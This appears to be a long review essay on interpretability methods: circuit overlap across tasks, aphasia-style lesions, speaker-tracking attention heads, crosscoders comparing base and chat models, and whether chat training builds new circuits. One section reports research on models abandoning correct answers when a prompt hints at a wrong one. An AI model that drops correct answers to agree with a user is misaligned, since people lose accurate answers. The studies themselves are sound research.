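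A model with a unified language network would have circuits for formal tasks that overlap a lot with one another and very little with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap (intersection over union) was only 0.15 for two formal tasks, compared with 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that's about 26 shared edges instead of 20.

Tasks with similar content overlapped the most. The two capitals tasks overlapped by 0.43, and the three tasks that involve tracking people or objects overlapped by 0.27 on average. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, the groups did not match the division between formal and functional tasks. The word category task was nearest to the tracking tasks.

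The functional tasks are posed in words, so their circuits might contain the formal circuits as a first stage. Hanna and colleagues checked this in two ways, the first of which was to measure what share of each circuit's edges also appeared in another. Large circuits covered small ones, whether formal or functional, and functional circuits did not contain the formal ones as a whole. The circuit for word categories covered many functional circuits better than they covered it.

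They then added two tasks with no sentences. One was arithmetic in symbols, such as "25 + 3 =", which they ran only in Llama. The other was repeating the last of four random tokens. Overlap between these tasks and the formal ones was still 0.09 on average. Since the new tasks have no grammar to process, the edges they share with the formal tasks must do something more general. Every circuit included every MLP layer, and most of the edges that all circuits shared ran from one MLP to another. Leaving out these common edges lowered the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

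### One circuit doing another's task

Cross-task faithfulness uses performance to measure how similar the circuits for two tasks are. The researcher keeps the circuit for one task, ablates everything else and runs the model on the second task. The score is the share of the full model's performance on the second task that remains.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
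|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

This measure separates formal from functional tasks. Circuits for formal tasks performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by these scores, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single neurons. But a circuit that achieves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on its own formal task typically achieves only 11 per cent on another, so these circuits are related, though not interchangeable.

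The measures give different results because overlap counts every edge equally, while performance depends on how much each edge matters. Suppose the circuits for agreement, plurals and entity tracking have 100 edges each, and the agreement circuit shares 20 edges with each of the other two. Both overlaps are 0.11. If the 20 edges shared with the plurals circuit carry the information that there is more than one thing, they might account for 40 per cent of performance on plurals. The 20 shared with the entity tracking circuit might do routine processing and account for 2 per cent of performance on that task. The cross-task scores would then be 0.40 and 0.02, if the edges' contributions are additive.

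A circuit can also overlap heavily with another task's circuit and still fail at that task. Suppose it contains 90 of the other circuit's 100 edges, plus 10 edges of its own, so the overlap is 90 / 110 = 0.82. If one of the 10 missing edges is the only route by which the answer reaches the output, the first circuit can't do the other task at all.

Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of whether two tasks use the same mechanism because it reflects the importance of each part. They would ideally weight the edges in the overlap too, but their method ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects. They also note that a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

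A cross-task faithfulness score near zero between formal and functional tasks doesn't imply that removing one task's circuit would leave the other task intact. Cross-task faithfulness is measured by keeping one circuit and ablating the rest of the model, whereas the dialogue test ablates one circuit and keeps the rest. Suppose entity tracking needs a chain of 100 edges, 20 of which also belong to the agreement circuit. The agreement circuit can't track entities by itself, so its cross-task score is 0. But removing it breaks the chain, so entity tracking fails.

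### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Clinical types of aphasia suggest a finer division within language itself. Roll and colleagues found that attention and MLP lesions caused different symptoms, even when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. The difference remained when they set weights to their average instead of zero, which makes it less likely that abnormal zeros explain it. The pattern was similar across the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

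The effects of a lesion also depended on its depth. Missing function words and unclear meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while false starts and halting speech peaked after damage about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Lesions beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. If the candidate circuit for dialogue lies in early layers and the control circuit in late ones, the two lesions could have different effects because of depth alone.

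In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and Roll and colleagues had to lesion several layers at once before the difference between attention and MLP layers reappeared. Instruction tuning reduced the overall number of symptoms after lesions by 81 per cent, though their proportions stayed similar. A lesion that seems harmless in a chat model may therefore do obvious harm in the base model it came from.

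Two other studies tried to produce particular types of aphasia. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 blocks, called experts, in each layer. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They then ranked the components by how much each contributed to this training, and silenced or scrambled the highest-ranked ones.

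These lesions caused more systematic, aphasia-like losses on a clinical test than random lesions of the same size, and the effects were easier to localise in the mixture-of-experts model. But learning to imitate a patient is different from losing the abilities the patient lost. The components that change most when a model learns to write halting sentences might control style, which could be easy to disturb without any loss of grammar.

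*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for lesions by their results. It used a classifier trained mainly on patients' transcripts, which estimates whether a text resembles healthy speech, one of three classes of aphasia, or the gibberish of a broken model. For each model, the search had three steps:

1. Remove each attention head by itself, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target type.
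2. Remove heads together in this order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore every head that the lesion can do without.

The study covered 11 models, two prompts and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. The prompts asked for the story of Cinderella and for instructions for making a sandwich. The search found a lesion that reached its target in 54 of the 66 combinations. In the other 12, the models produced only gibberish. With 101 of its heads removed, Llama-2-13B still replied that it knew the story of Cinderella but then told it in broken fragments.

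The 54 successful lesions don't support separate circuits for grammar, which Broca's aphasia disrupts, and meaning, which Wernicke's disrupts. When the search found both types of lesion in the same model on the same prompt, the two shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller one. When removing a single head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, the answer usually became more like Wernicke's too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between the two effects.

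The Broca and Wernicke lesions also produced the intended type in only one of 184 answers to prompts outside the search. They did impair the models generally, lowering the median score on short comprehension and repetition questions from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. The search was designed to find sets of heads that would give a particular answer a particular label, and it seems to have found little else.

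The effect of restoring heads is also evidence against a specialised circuit. For most heads, restoring just one was enough to remove the target label, but 80 per cent of the repaired answers were gibberish and only 13 per cent resembled healthy speech. If the lesion had disabled a component for grammar, partial repair should have made the speech healthier.

Adding a direction to the activations of intact models worked better than lesioning them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* took the average difference between activations on patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts and added it while the model wrote. On new prompts, 67 of 153 answers showed the intended type of aphasia, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The directions for the two types were nearly parallel (median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 means identical directions), so most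 of the difference between aphasic and healthy speech was common to both types. Chat and screenplay may well be related in a similar way. If so, a search for heads that matter to chat will mostly find heads that also matter to screenplay.

A researcher could easily repeat the mistake with dialogue by selecting heads for the dissociation itself, searching for the set whose ablation harms chat most and the screenplay least. It is safer to choose heads by their effect on chat alone, so that if ablating them spares the control texts, the selection method did not build in that result.

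### Comparing the control texts with one another

If circuits for agreement and plurals overlap so little even though both belong to formal language, there is no reason to assume that the model handles a screenplay, quoted speech and second-person prose with the same components. These three control formats in the dialogue test form a much weaker category than formal language, which looked like a natural category before anyone compared its members. The three formats have little in common except that none of them is a chat.

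To find out, the researcher can search for a separate circuit for the pronoun switch in each format, using the same method and faithfulness threshold, and then run each circuit on all the other formats. The invented scores below show cross-format faithfulness in two cases that the ordinary test would not distinguish.

| Circuit and format tested | Chat stands apart | Every format stands apart |
|---|---|---|
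| Same format, new items | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chat and plain transcript | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chat and a control text | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two different control texts | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A model might use one circuit to choose pronouns in conversation with a user and another for most other writing, or it might use a separate circuit for each format, in which case the chat circuit is no more remarkable than the one for screenplays. Either way, the chat circuit is useless for control texts, and removing it might spare all of them. The circuit could therefore be specific to chat in both cases, but only the first would justify saying that the model treats chat differently from text in general.

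The top row matters because even two circuits for the same format would not score 1. The two capitals tasks are nearly identical, yet their circuits overlapped by only 0.43. Without comparing two circuits for the same format, found on separate sets of items, a researcher could mistake errors in the circuit search for a difference between formats. Each pair also needs to be tested in both directions, because large circuits tend to perform better than small ones on other tasks.

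The same comparison should include removing circuits, because cross-task faithfulness can't be used to predict which tasks the model will still perform after a removal. Removing each format's circuit in turn and testing all five formats gives 25 damage scores, which takes little extra work once the circuits are known. Suppose removing either the screenplay or the quoted-speech circuit damages performance on both formats, while performance on second-person prose drops only when its own circuit is removed, perhaps because the model can solve it by copying. One control circuit could then represent screenplay and quoted speech, but second-person prose would need its own. Averaging the prose's damage score with the others would hide this difference.

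## Attention heads that track who is speaking

A model must keep track of who is speaking in chats, screenplays and quoted speech, so if all three share a circuit, that circuit may well track the speaker. *Inherited Heads* offers some of the most direct evidence about attention heads that do this. In it, Bojro Das studied audio language models, which take in recorded speech as well as text.

### Six voices in one recording

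Das joined six five-second clips, each of a different person reading aloud, and asked three models to describe what one of the speakers talks about. A program then checked which clip's transcript the description matched, if any. Guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, but the models were right only 6 to 16 per cent of the time because they often described the wrong speaker or gave a description that matched no clip. Das cites a benchmark of 20 speech language models, *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), as evidence that other models have the same weakness.

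To rank the heads, Das asked about each speaker in turn and recorded how much attention each head paid to each clip from the last token of the prompt. *Gaze Heads* (2026) had used a similar ranking for models that describe comic strips. It scores a head by its "mass", the attention it pays to the item in question. Das compared this with a second score, selectivity:

mass = average of (attention to the clip asked about)

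selectivity = average of (attention to the clip asked about / attention to all six clips)

Suppose one head always gives 12 per cent of its attention to each of six clips. Its mass is 0.12, and its selectivity is 1/6 because its attention doesn't depend on the question. Another head gives 5 per cent to the clip asked about and 1 per cent to each of the others, so its mass is 0.05 and its selectivity is 0.50. The first head ranks higher by mass, though only the second head's attention changes with the question.

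The top 100 heads by mass and the top 100 by selectivity had 69 heads in common in one model, 37 in another and only 4 in the third, Ultravox. Steering Ultravox with the heads chosen by mass produced the right speaker on 1.7 per cent of trials, fewer than with no steering. Those heads were also about 17 layers earlier than the ones chosen by selectivity, so depth may explain the failure.

To steer the models, Das used the 100 most selective heads, under a tenth of each model's total. Das added a constant B to these heads' attention scores for every position in the chosen clip and subtracted B for the other five clips. Without any training, the models then described the chosen speaker on 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of trials.

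Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so a B of 5 multiplies the chosen clip's weight by about 148 and divides the other clips' weights by the same amount, before the head rescales everything to add up to 1. For an invented head that mostly attends to the prompt, this gives:

| | Chosen clip | Other five clips | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| B = 2 | 14% | 1% | 85% |
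| B = 5 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% |

At a B of 2, most of the extra attention comes from the other clips, but at a B of 5 most of it must come from elsewhere, because the other clips held only 10 per cent of the attention to begin with. Das measured the same shift in Ultravox, where the other speakers supplied 82 per cent of the extra attention at a B of 2 and only 17 per cent at a B of 5. At a B of 5, where steering succeeded on 98.7 per cent of trials, the rest came from the prompt and from the first token, where models often place attention that carries no information about the input. The intervention therefore overrides much of what the heads normally do. It shows what the heads can pass on, which may be more than they pass on without the intervention.

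### Heads chosen without any audio

An audio language model contains a text model. In Ultravox, the text model's weights are unchanged, and in SALMONN they have small trained adjustments. Qwen2-Audio's developers trained its language model together with the audio part, so Das used a related text model for the comparison.

Das gave the text models a written version of the task, with six transcribed passages labelled "Segment 1" to "Segment 6" and a question about one of them. Das ranked the text models' heads on these passages, then steered the heads at the same positions in the audio models.

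| Model | Success with heads chosen on audio | Success with heads chosen on text | Success with one random set | Heads in both top hundreds | Shared heads expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.3% | 95.0% | 12.5% | 66 | 24.5 |
| Ultravox | 99.0% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 71 | 19.9 |
| SALMONN | 90.7% | 80.8% | 15.0% | 74 | 19.5 |

The two success rates for chosen heads come from different recordings. Das tested the text-ranked heads on only 20 recordings, all from the batch used to choose the audio heads. This doesn't unfairly favor the text-ranked heads, since they were chosen without audio, but it makes the two columns only roughly comparable. All three audio models also ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have distorted the rankings.

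Most of these heads also respond to a question about a numbered passage on a page, so they may select any labelled segment, whether or not anybody is speaking. The name "speaker heads" would therefore be too narrow, though someone who had seen only the audio experiment could easily have chosen it.

It is less clear that the shared heads matter because they are shared. Steering with only these heads succeeded on 97.5, 95.0 and 77.5 per cent of trials in the three models, while random subsets of the same size, drawn from the 100 audio heads, averaged 93.6, 91.7 and 86.4 per cent. Almost any two-thirds of the 100 heads seems to be enough to steer a model, but half is not. In Ultravox, steering with the top 50 succeeded on 69.2 per cent of trials, compared with 98.3 per cent for all 100 on the same recordings.

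### Speaker, segment or position

Each person in the recordings reads one clip, and the six clips always occupy the same positions in the input. The third speaker, the third segment and the third sixth of the recording therefore correspond to the same tokens, so a head could be tracking the speaker, the segment or the position.

For audio, Das checked for an effect of position only by comparing success rates across the six clips. In Ultravox, the rates varied by just 4 percentage points, but they were so close to 100 per cent that they had little room to vary. A stronger test moves the content to other positions. Das did this only with images, placing six comic panels side by side or stacking them, which put a panel's tokens in different places. Heads found on one layout steered the model on the other in 59.2 per cent of trials, compared with 32.5 per cent for a random set. But 80 of the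 100 heads were the same for both layouts, so this evidence is weak too. Having one person read both the second and the fifth clip would be a simple way to separate voices from segments. When the model is asked about that person, a head that follows the voice should attend to both clips.

Position is a serious alternative explanation for short chats too. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how models retrieve facts from lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The models relied more on position for the first and last items, and more on two other mechanisms for items in the middle. A two-line chat has only a first and a last line, so a circuit that seems to track Ana may only be tracking the first line. Adding a few turns before and after the line about the keys would help distinguish between these explanations.

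Successful steering also doesn't show that the model tracks speakers, because Das chose the clip for the model. It shows that the heads can pass on a clip's content, but the model must also work out which clip belongs to the speaker. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that different heads do these two jobs in a vision-language model. Of the 32 heads it identified as reading the item to be described, 23 were in the published top 100 from *Gaze Heads*. Of 18 heads involved in working out which item to read, only 3 were in that top 100, about as many as expected by chance. In the pronoun switch, ranking heads by attention might similarly find those that attend to Ana's "my" but miss those that establish that Ana is not the current speaker.

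Das used neither chats nor the four control formats, and steered heads instead of ablating them. Ablation would have revealed little on the audio task, because the intact models already score below chance. The text-ranked heads are a better starting point. A researcher could ablate them in a chat model and score the pronoun switch in every format. If these heads select labelled segments in general, ablating them should impair performance on chats, transcripts and screenplays alike. It should also impair answers about a numbered list in which nobody speaks, which would be a useful format to add.

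### How much random sets of heads vary

Das also split each audio hundred into the heads it shared with the text model's top hundred and the heads it did not, and compared each part with five random sets. Every random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the part it was compared with. These are the steering success rates for two of the models, with the random sets in ascending order:

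| Model and part | Number of heads | Five random sets | Real set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, not shared | 29 | 0.8, 15.8, 32.5, 38.3, 65.0% | 38.3% |
| Ultravox, shared | 71 | 15.0, 20.0, 20.8, 21.7, 40.8% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, not shared | 34 | 13.3, 14.2, 15.0, 15.8, 15.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, shared | 66 | 7.5, 10.0, 16.7, 18.3, 23.3% | 97.5% |

Accuracy varies by 64.2 percentage points across the random sets in the first row and by 2.5 points in the third. With only one random set, Das could have reported that the 29 Ultravox heads beat the control by 37.5 points or lost to it by 26.7, depending on the set. The spread is also hard to predict from the number of heads, since larger sets varied less in Ultravox but more in Qwen2-Audio.

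An ordinary confidence interval would not show how much the results depend on which heads were drawn. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so if the true rate is 30 per cent, the standard error is about √(0.3 × 0.7 / 120) = 0.042, or 4 percentage points. The five random sets in the first row have a standard deviation of about 24 points. Adding recordings would reduce the standard error but not the variation between sets.

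In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) used a better control. They removed the part of the activations associated with emotions from two small Qwen models and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from 50 random removals. They scaled the emotion removal so that it changed the activations about as much as the random removals did. When the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, removing the emotion part lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than the random removals did in one model and by 1.10 points more in the other. Differences this small would mean very little if they were measured against a single random removal. For the confidence intervals, they resampled the random removals as well as the examples.

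Random lesions in the dialogue test may vary less than random steering does, but checking this requires drawing many random lesions in each format. The choice of random set hardly matters for a result like 95.0 per cent against a best random score of 40.8 per cent, but it matters a great deal if the control lesion causes damage of 0.30 to the screenplay and the only random lesion causes 0.10.

### The current speaker and the other party

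To handle the pronoun switch, a model could store the owner of the keys in relative terms, as the current speaker or the other party. It could instead store separate facts about the user and the assistant, which would be much more specific to chat.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents each speaker's emotions. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They then used Claude's activations on these dialogues to compute a direction for each emotion in four situations, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

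| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Current speaker | Other party |
| The assistant's emotion | Other party | Current speaker |

The two "current speaker" directions were very similar, as were the two "other party" directions, but the current-speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the other-party ones. The model therefore represents an angry human during the human's turn in almost the same way as an angry assistant during the assistant's turn. The pattern remained when Sofroniew and colleagues renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant.

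At least for emotions, Claude's activations separate the current speaker from the other party without tying either to the user or the assistant. This evidence comes from the angles between directions, so it doesn't show that the model needs the distinction to tell the speakers apart. The "other party" directions also seem to partly represent how the current speaker might react. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found much of the same general arrangement of emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B, but left out the analyses concerning the assistant.

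Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar split in an open model, Qwen3-32B. Lindsey also worked on the emotion study, so the two studies are not fully independent. Their prompts described eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. They trained a classifier that could learn several codes for the same trait. It learned one code for the character being described and another for the character just before, and the weights for the two codes correlated at only 0.11.

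The same two codes appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and even when they described themselves. Neither code was permanently assigned to either speaker. The only sign that the model handled the user differently was that information from the user stayed readable further into the conversation.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model doesn't use everything a classifier can read. For example, it used the code for the previous character to work out who came after Alice, but not to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, even though the answer was there. So a researcher who can read the owner of the keys from the activations at Ben's last word still has to show, by patching or ablation, that the pronoun depends on that information.

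Both studies make a dialogue-specific circuit for the pronoun switch less likely, because the switch needs a relative code and the model seems to have one that also works for named characters and stories. The test will therefore most likely show general speaker tracking, with ablation impairing performance on the screenplay and quoted speech as well as on chat.

### Features that depend on the assistant's role

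Other features do depend on role. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B-IT answering as the assistant, playing a persona such as a janitor or a dog, and writing a story. One feature, which when amplified makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and for each persona. Features that induce the assistant's traits were almost absent from stories. A feature linked to immersive writing appeared in every story but in only 4.3 per cent of assistant samples.

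This resembles the dialogue test's distinction between taking one side of a conversation and writing lines for other people. But Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally common in every setting, as a general speaker-tracking feature would be. Their results therefore can't show how much the settings have in common. The features they kept mostly affect manner and identity, and nothing suggests that the model uses them to identify whose keys are missing.

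A chat model could therefore track speakers with components it also uses outside dialogue and still have separate components for sounding like an assistant. A circuit that fails the double dissociation test when the researcher scores pronouns might pass when the researcher scores offers of help.

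## What chat training adds to a model

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then training it further on conversations between a user and an assistant. If the further training creates components for conversation, a researcher could look for them by comparing the chat model with its base version. But the base model's training text already includes many plays, interviews and forum threads, so components that handle dialogue may form before chat training.

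### One dictionary for two models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for such comparisons, the crosscoder, in 2024. Like a sparse autoencoder, it breaks activations down into features, but it takes in the activations of both models on the same text and learns a single list of features for the two. Each feature has one activation, f, which measures how strongly the feature is present in the text. It also has two directions, b for the base model and c for the chat model. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations as a sum over the features:

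base activation ≈ constant + sum of f × b

chat activation ≈ constant + sum of f × c

If a feature is useful only for rebuilding the chat model's activations, b should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

relative difference = ½ × [1 + (length of c − length of b) / (the longer of the two)]

The relative difference is 1 if b has length 0, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature "chat-only" if its relative difference is at least 0.9. They trained a standard crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 features met this threshold. When they checked these features against the base model's activations, about two-thirds were present there too.

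### Features that only looked new

The training method caused this error. A crosscoder should use few features at a time so that they are easier to interpret. The standard version encourages this with an L1 penalty, which adds f × (length of b + length of c) to the loss for every feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty makes a shared feature look chat-only.

In an error called complete shrinkage, a crosscoder records a feature as absent from the base model when it is present there. In a simplified crosscoder, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the length of each direction and stops at zero. Suppose a feature has a true length of 5 in the chat model and 4 in the base model, and the penalty subtracts 4. The crosscoder then records lengths of 1 and 0. The relative difference between the recorded lengths is 1, although the feature is four-fifths as strong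 in the base model as in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose a feature has f = 1 and both its directions have length 1, so the penalty is 2. If the crosscoder replaced it with two features, one for each model, the penalty would still be 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder may therefore learn the pair instead, and the chat model's feature will look chat-only. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs with nearly identical directions. In about 60 per cent of them, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so the models seem to encode some concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

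To detect false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues calculated the scale at which each feature's chat direction best fits the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 4/5 = 0.8, which is above their cutoff of 0.6, so the feature would count as a false chat-only feature.

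To fix this, they used a different training rule, BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so using two features where one would do leaves room for fewer others.

| Model | Chat-only with L1 | Of these, false | Chat-only with BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
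| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |

Besides discarding false features, the new rule found more of the real ones. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the largest relative difference from each Gemma crosscoder. With BatchTopK, 301 of them had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 under the L1 penalty.

Still, 134 is an incomplete count of what chat training added to Gemma. BatchTopK favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a variant that reserves one set of features for each model and another for what they share. This may make exclusive features easier to find, but the researcher chooses the size of each set, so the sizes aren't evidence of how many exclusive features exist.

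A search for a dialogue circuit can go wrong in much the same way as the L1 crosscoder. Suppose a head has an importance of 5 in chat and 4 in the screenplay, and the researcher keeps every head above 4.5. The head will be in the chat circuit but not the screenplay circuit, so it will look specific to chat. The researcher can avoid this with a similar remedy, by measuring the head's effect in both formats before applying any cutoff.

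### The features that remained

Most of the genuine chat-only features that Minder and colleagues describe concern what the user wants and whether the model should comply. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions or to stereotypes. Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, or requests for a summary or a reply of a certain length. These features also affect the model's behaviour. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the feature for harmful requests and asked the model how to make cheese, it replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, then gave some.

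One feature, which responds to personal questions, is a little closer to the pronoun switch. Its activation is 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" But it seems to detect questions about the model itself, which is different from working out whose keys are missing. None of the features described tracks speakers. This agrees with the evidence that models track speakers with components they also use for stories, although a crosscoder on one layer could easily miss a circuit spread over several.

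Minder and colleagues then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the features could reproduce. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat version of chosen features and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact chat model's.

On 512 chats, replacing all the features closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models over full responses, and 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens. The features therefore account for the start of a reply better than the rest of it. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct carried slightly more of the difference than the features did.

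The test also supported the new training rule, BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues split the 3,176 highest-ranked features from each crosscoder into an upper and a lower half. With BatchTopK, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap on the early tokens, compared with 6 per cent for the lower half. With the older L1 penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower, so a feature's rank was only weakly related to its effect on chat behaviour.

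### Template tokens and conversation

About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Minder and colleagues also tested using the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence from the chat model was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens. This substitution approximated the chat model as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly better.

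A feature can be active on a template token because of what came before it, so these features may do more than detect the template. For one feature, 96.6 per cent of the activity falls on template tokens, yet it becomes active only after the model has refused a request. The many attention heads before the middle layer could have copied information from the messages to the template tokens, and the chat model may use these tokens to store a summary of the conversation.

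A candidate circuit that acts at the chat-format markers could be detecting the format or storing information about the conversation there. If ablating the circuit doesn't impair performance on the plainly labelled transcript, which has no markers, the circuit is specific to the chat format, even if it stores a real fact about the conversation, such as who owns the keys.

Removing the markers still leaves other signs of a role, such as style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that classifiers trained only on role tags also respond to untagged text written in a role's style. "I will help look for" sounds like an assistant even when Ben is a character in a screenplay. A circuit that responds to this style could matter in every format and be mistaken for one that tracks speakers. The researcher could write a second set of items in which Ben is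 less obliging and begins, "All right, all right, I'm looking for". The right word is still "your", so a circuit that tracks speakers should matter as much for these items as for the first set.

### Old heads in a new format

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". People often blame this on chat training, which makes it easier to use for studying whether that training builds new circuits or reuses old ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced the behaviour through base and chat-trained models, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

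In three of the five chat models that Gupta and colleagues tested, eight attention heads caused most of the switches to a wrong answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on a prompt without the hint restored 69 to 92 per cent of the correct answers, compared with at most 8 per cent for random heads. Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's query and output weights for several such heads into Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The share of hints that Tulu 3 followed barely changed, from 0.80 to between 0.81 and 0.82, so chat training evidently did not create the behaviour by changing those weights.

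Gupta and colleagues found that chat training seemed to make four of six models more easily swayed in chat format, but this increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four when the base and chat-trained versions got the same questions in plain text, which base models handle well. The chat-format comparison was misleading because four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

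A small amount of training was enough to make the model use the old heads in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. The trained model then followed 86 to 94 per cent of hints in chat format, compared with 80 per cent for a version trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the same eight heads reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the switches.

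Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question and compared this with the same eight texts without chat roles. On 41 items that the Llama base model had answered correctly in both formats, it switched to the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time with the roles and never without them. The exact figures don't mean much, because the 41 items came from only 11 questions and the comparison was unplanned. But anyone who studied these heads only in chat format, before and after training, could easily have mistaken them for a circuit built by chat training.

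Training can also change what a head receives from earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues compared two checkpoints of one model, from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that made hints more effective. Swapping the attention patterns of six layers just below the important heads moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. Similarly, a candidate circuit for dialogue could matter more after chat training even if its own weights change little.

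Other evidence favours reuse too. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete a span of years with a later year. The circuit still resembled the original afterwards, and an important head they examined attended to the same things as before, so training seems to have amplified the head without changing its function.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that findings of this kind may apply only when the base model can already do the task. This limit is reasonable, and it implies that reuse is more likely for some parts of conversation than for others. A base model that can finish a scene from a novel must already be able to change "my" to "your", but its training includes far fewer examples of keeping a reply to the length a user asked for.

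### The assistant before chat training

Part of the assistant's character also seems to predate chat training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and averaged each model's activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over all the fully played roles from the average when the model answered as itself. This gives a direction from other characters towards the default assistant.

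Lu and colleagues tested the effect of this direction on base models by adding it to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They then had each model continue openings such as "My job is to". The continuations described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. When the opening was "I would describe myself as", words such as "friendly" and "helpful" became more common.

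Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model, and that chat training adds associations such as being an AI. They also found that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma. This is weaker evidence because the base model was reading responses written by the chat model. The result shows that the base model can tell the characters apart when reading, but not that it can play them. The steering results don't have this weakness, but they cover only two models.

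Even a circuit for sounding like an assistant might not be specific to chat. If it comes from the components that the base model uses to write a helpful consultant in a novel, ablating it should also change how the chat model writes that consultant's lines. A screenplay with a helpful professional would therefore be a stricter control than one about Ana and Ben.

### The same lesion in both checkpoints

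A chat model usually has the same heads as its base model, in the same positions, so a researcher can ablate the candidate circuit in both. Suppose the lesion in the chat model gives damage of 0.90 to chat, 0.80 to the transcript and 0.10 to the screenplay, as in a true double dissociation. The base model could still give any of these invented scores:

| Damage to the base model's transcript | Damage to its screenplay | Most likely history of the circuit |
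|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | It was already specific to conversation |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | It handled speakers in general, and chat training narrowed its use |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Chat training created it or gave it a new job |

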